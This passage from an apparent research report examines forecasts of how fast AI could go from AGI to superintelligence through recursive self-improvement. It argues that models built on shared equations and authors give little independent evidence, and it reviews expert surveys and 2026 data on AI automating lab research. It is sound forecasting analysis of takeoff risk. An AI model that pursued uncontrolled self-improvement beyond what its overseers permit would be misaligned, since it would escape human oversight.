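Superintelligence could still arrive within a few years in most of these cases. Under the conversion based on Greenblatt's estimates, it is 3.3 to 8.3 OOMs beyond the best human. With three-month cycles, software improves by 10 OOMs in roughly four to eight years, without a singularity.

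The time from AGI to superintelligence depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research, as well as on the length of the research cycle. Burtsev's preprint *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) fixes the delay at half a year and varies the strength of this effect. The resulting times range from under six months to about 53 years. The thresholds for AGI and superintelligence are illustrative, and Burtsev doesn't offer the results as forecasts. The shortest time is less than one delay because improvements started before AGI keep arriving after it.

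Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the pace then stayed constant. Greenblatt guesses that about six years of progress at the recent rate separate automated AI research from a superintelligent AI researcher. At ten times that rate, closing the gap would take about seven months. But if each training run took three months, a developer could finish only two new systems in that time, and each would have to be about three years of progress ahead of the one before.

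## Whether agreement among the models is independent evidence

Several of the faster results are close together. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI, the AI 2027 forecast has a median of 13 months from the superhuman coder, and Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could reach ten times today's pace in 17 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had used separate methods. The teams overlap and use many of the same equations and data, so one mistake could affect most of the results at once.

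### Shared equations, data and authors

The research equation goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. It belongs to semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research drives growth but steady growth requires an ever-larger research effort. Davidson took the equation from this literature for his compute-centric model. GATE, the software-only models, the linked-sector model and METR's simpler model all use versions of it.

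The compute-centric model and GATE also estimate the computation needed for AGI in the same way. According to the AI Futures Project, both follow Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which based its estimate on the computation it would take to train a human brain. If the brain is a poor guide to what AI needs, both models are wrong, probably in the same direction. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem by extrapolating METR's results on the length of tasks AI can complete.

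The estimates of r also come from a small group of researchers. Chan and colleagues take theirs from Ho and Whitfill, who used a method that Ho had developed with Erdil and Besiroglu. The linked-sector model draws on a 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and others, and on the 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which Jones co-wrote and later used in his own model with Tonetti.

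| Person | Work on the models and their inputs |
|---|---|
| Tom Davidson | Compute-centric model, software-only simulation, linked-sector model, paper by Chan and colleagues |
| Thomas Houlden | Software-only simulation, linked-sector model |
| Anton Korinek | Linked-sector model, paper by Chan and colleagues |
| Ege Erdil | GATE, estimates of r |
| Anson Ho | Two sets of estimates of r, analysis of GATE's results |
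| Daniel Kokotajlo | Explanation of Davidson's framework, AI 2027, AI Futures Model |
| Charles Jones | Research equation, study by Bloom and colleagues, weak-link models |

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson credits Kokotajlo with writing most of the section that explains the framework. He also thanks Epoch AI, which later released GATE, for building the online version of his model.

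Most of the models that use effective compute also assume that doubling software efficiency always does as much as doubling hardware, although some algorithms help much more in large training runs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

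C = min(A, T) × T

If T is fixed, capability stops rising once A reaches T, however good the algorithms become. The real limit is presumably less strict, but even a weak one would make every software-only result too fast.

### What shared errors cost

A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose there are n equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho). At 0 the errors are unrelated, and at 1 they always move together. If v is the variance of one estimate, then:

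variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent estimates, the variance would be v/n. The correlated estimates are therefore worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
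| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

More models of the same kind add almost no independent evidence. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, five models are equivalent to 1.19 independent estimates, and a sixth raises that only to 1.20. A good estimate from outside this family, with unrelated errors, would raise it to 2.19, which is more than any number of new models within the family could.

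The correlation of 0.8 is a judgement, because measuring it would require comparing the models' predictions with a real takeoff. A single number is also too simple, because some pairs of models are more closely related than others. The software-only simulation and the linked-sector model share two authors, while Jones and Tonetti's model shares none with AI 2027. Shared authors probably matter less than shared equations, since people who work together can still disagree. Kokotajlo and Davidson, for instance, have used values of r that differ by a factor of three. But even if the correlation were 0.5, the five models would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

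Climate scientists have studied this problem with data. Many climate models share code because research centres often borrow it from one another. In *Climate Model Genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) found that models from the same centre, or with the same atmospheric component, tend to simulate similar climates. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2011) compared 24 models' simulations of the twentieth-century climate with observations. The models' errors were so similar that the 24 were worth only about eight independent models. In the formula above, a correlation of just 0.09 produces that reduction.

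A shared assumption is a problem only if it is wrong. Climate models all rely on the laws of physics, which scientists have tested far more thoroughly than the research equation used in takeoff models, so takeoff models are more likely than climate models to share a serious error.

### What agreement can still show

The biologist Richard Levins made the best-known case for comparing simplified models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that every model leaves something out, but if several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers of science call this method robustness analysis.

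One result that passes this test fairly well is the rule that fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1 and nothing else holds it back. The rule doesn't depend on which model describes AI's contribution correctly. Davidson's model represents that contribution as a share of tasks, the AI Futures Model as coding and research taste, and the linked-sector model as labour spread across the economy.

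It does depend on the research equation, though, and it can fail under Trammell's limit on parallel work. The durations are much less robust.

The AI Futures Model is the best evidence that the fast results are more than repetition. Its developers estimated the acceleration by a new method and got a slower median, but the model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as their old median. This is stronger evidence than another model using the old r would have been, although largely the same people chose the milestones and parameters.

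Models with a common origin can also reach very different conclusions. The fastest models and Jones's own weak-link models use versions of the same equation. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Erdil argues for AI timelines of several decades, while Lifland's are short. In the survey it analyses, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so forecasting records give no reason yet to prefer either side. These disagreements suggest that 0.8 is too high for the models as a whole, but it may be about right for the fast results at the start of this section.

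### Surveys of AI researchers

People who had no part in the models could supply a more independent estimate. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 rounds, which asked directly about the time from human-level to vastly superhuman AI. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that this would happen within 30 years.

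These answers suggest that a typical researcher thinks a takeoff of a year or two is possible but unlikely. The respondents are largely independent of the modellers, but few of them had studied the question closely. Their answers also depend heavily on wording. In the latest round, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% date of 2098. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

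This gap of 56 years between two similar milestones remains partly unexplained. With differences that large, we can't use the surveys to decide whether 13 months or three years is the better estimate. The sample also isn't representative. About 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

A newer poll asked about AGI and superintelligence separately. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% said AGI already exists, and 6% said superintelligence does. So at least about 16% think AI has reached AGI but not superintelligence. The published percentages don't show how long they expect the step from one to the other to take.

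Forecasters have also estimated the chance of a sharp acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. This question is closer to what the models calculate, but it has a fixed deadline, so a forecaster could give a low probability because they expect automation to arrive after 2029, rather than because they expect slow progress once it arrives.

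### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues compare the feedback in AI research with the strength it would need to sustain acceleration without more staff or compute. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.
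2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. With those values, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic staff's own estimates suggest, the gain was about 9% per point.

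Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold.

Other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, productivity rose by about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The result also depends heavily on the first step, which uses threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. The paper lists another estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and feedback of 9% would exceed it.

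The calculation is only partly independent of the models. Halperin helped develop the linked-sector model, and Trammell, Whitfill and Wu wrote other work on limits to an explosion. The threefold growth rate comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and others. The calculation's new evidence comes from people who use AI in their research.

That evidence comes from a period in which people still direct the research, so it can't show how strong the feedback will be after full automation. The paper does offer a formula that gives a rough idea:

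productivity gain per point = γ × s

Here γ (gamma) measures how much an extra point of ability is worth compared with running more AI researchers, and s is the share of research spending used to run them. Existing estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. If AI labour were the only research input, the gain would be 15% to 30% per point, at or above the original threshold. If experiments took two thirds of the spending, the gain would be only 5% to 10%. Full automation might therefore not be enough if experiments remain expensive. The estimate of γ is also weak, because it combines results from two older studies of different tasks and models.

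### Measured research speed in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research:

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
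| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gain | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimates in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |

The first two figures come from Chan and colleagues, the others from Cunningham and colleagues. Most of the figures measure activity or use, which can grow much faster than research results. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled is closer to the quantity the models use. That doubling is much smaller than the eightfold increase in code, as one would expect if experiments and human decisions still limit the work.

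These figures are good evidence that AI already speeds up its own development, and they don't depend on the research equation. They are much weaker evidence about what happens after full automation. Part of the current speed-up comes from AI taking over a larger share of the work, and that share can't rise above 100%. After that, further acceleration depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

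Early gains could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only one part of the training process. If two parts each use half the compute and AI reduces one part's use to zero, overall efficiency doubles, then stops improving until the other part also becomes more efficient. AI companies may now be making their fastest gains on the parts whose results are easiest to check.

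Burtsev shows that we can't tell from the pace of progress alone whether the feedback sustains itself. In his model, self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. A more useful measure is how much each gain in ability adds to research productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues want to track over time. Doing this well requires knowing what share of research budgets companies spend on running AI researchers, and they found no public data on it.
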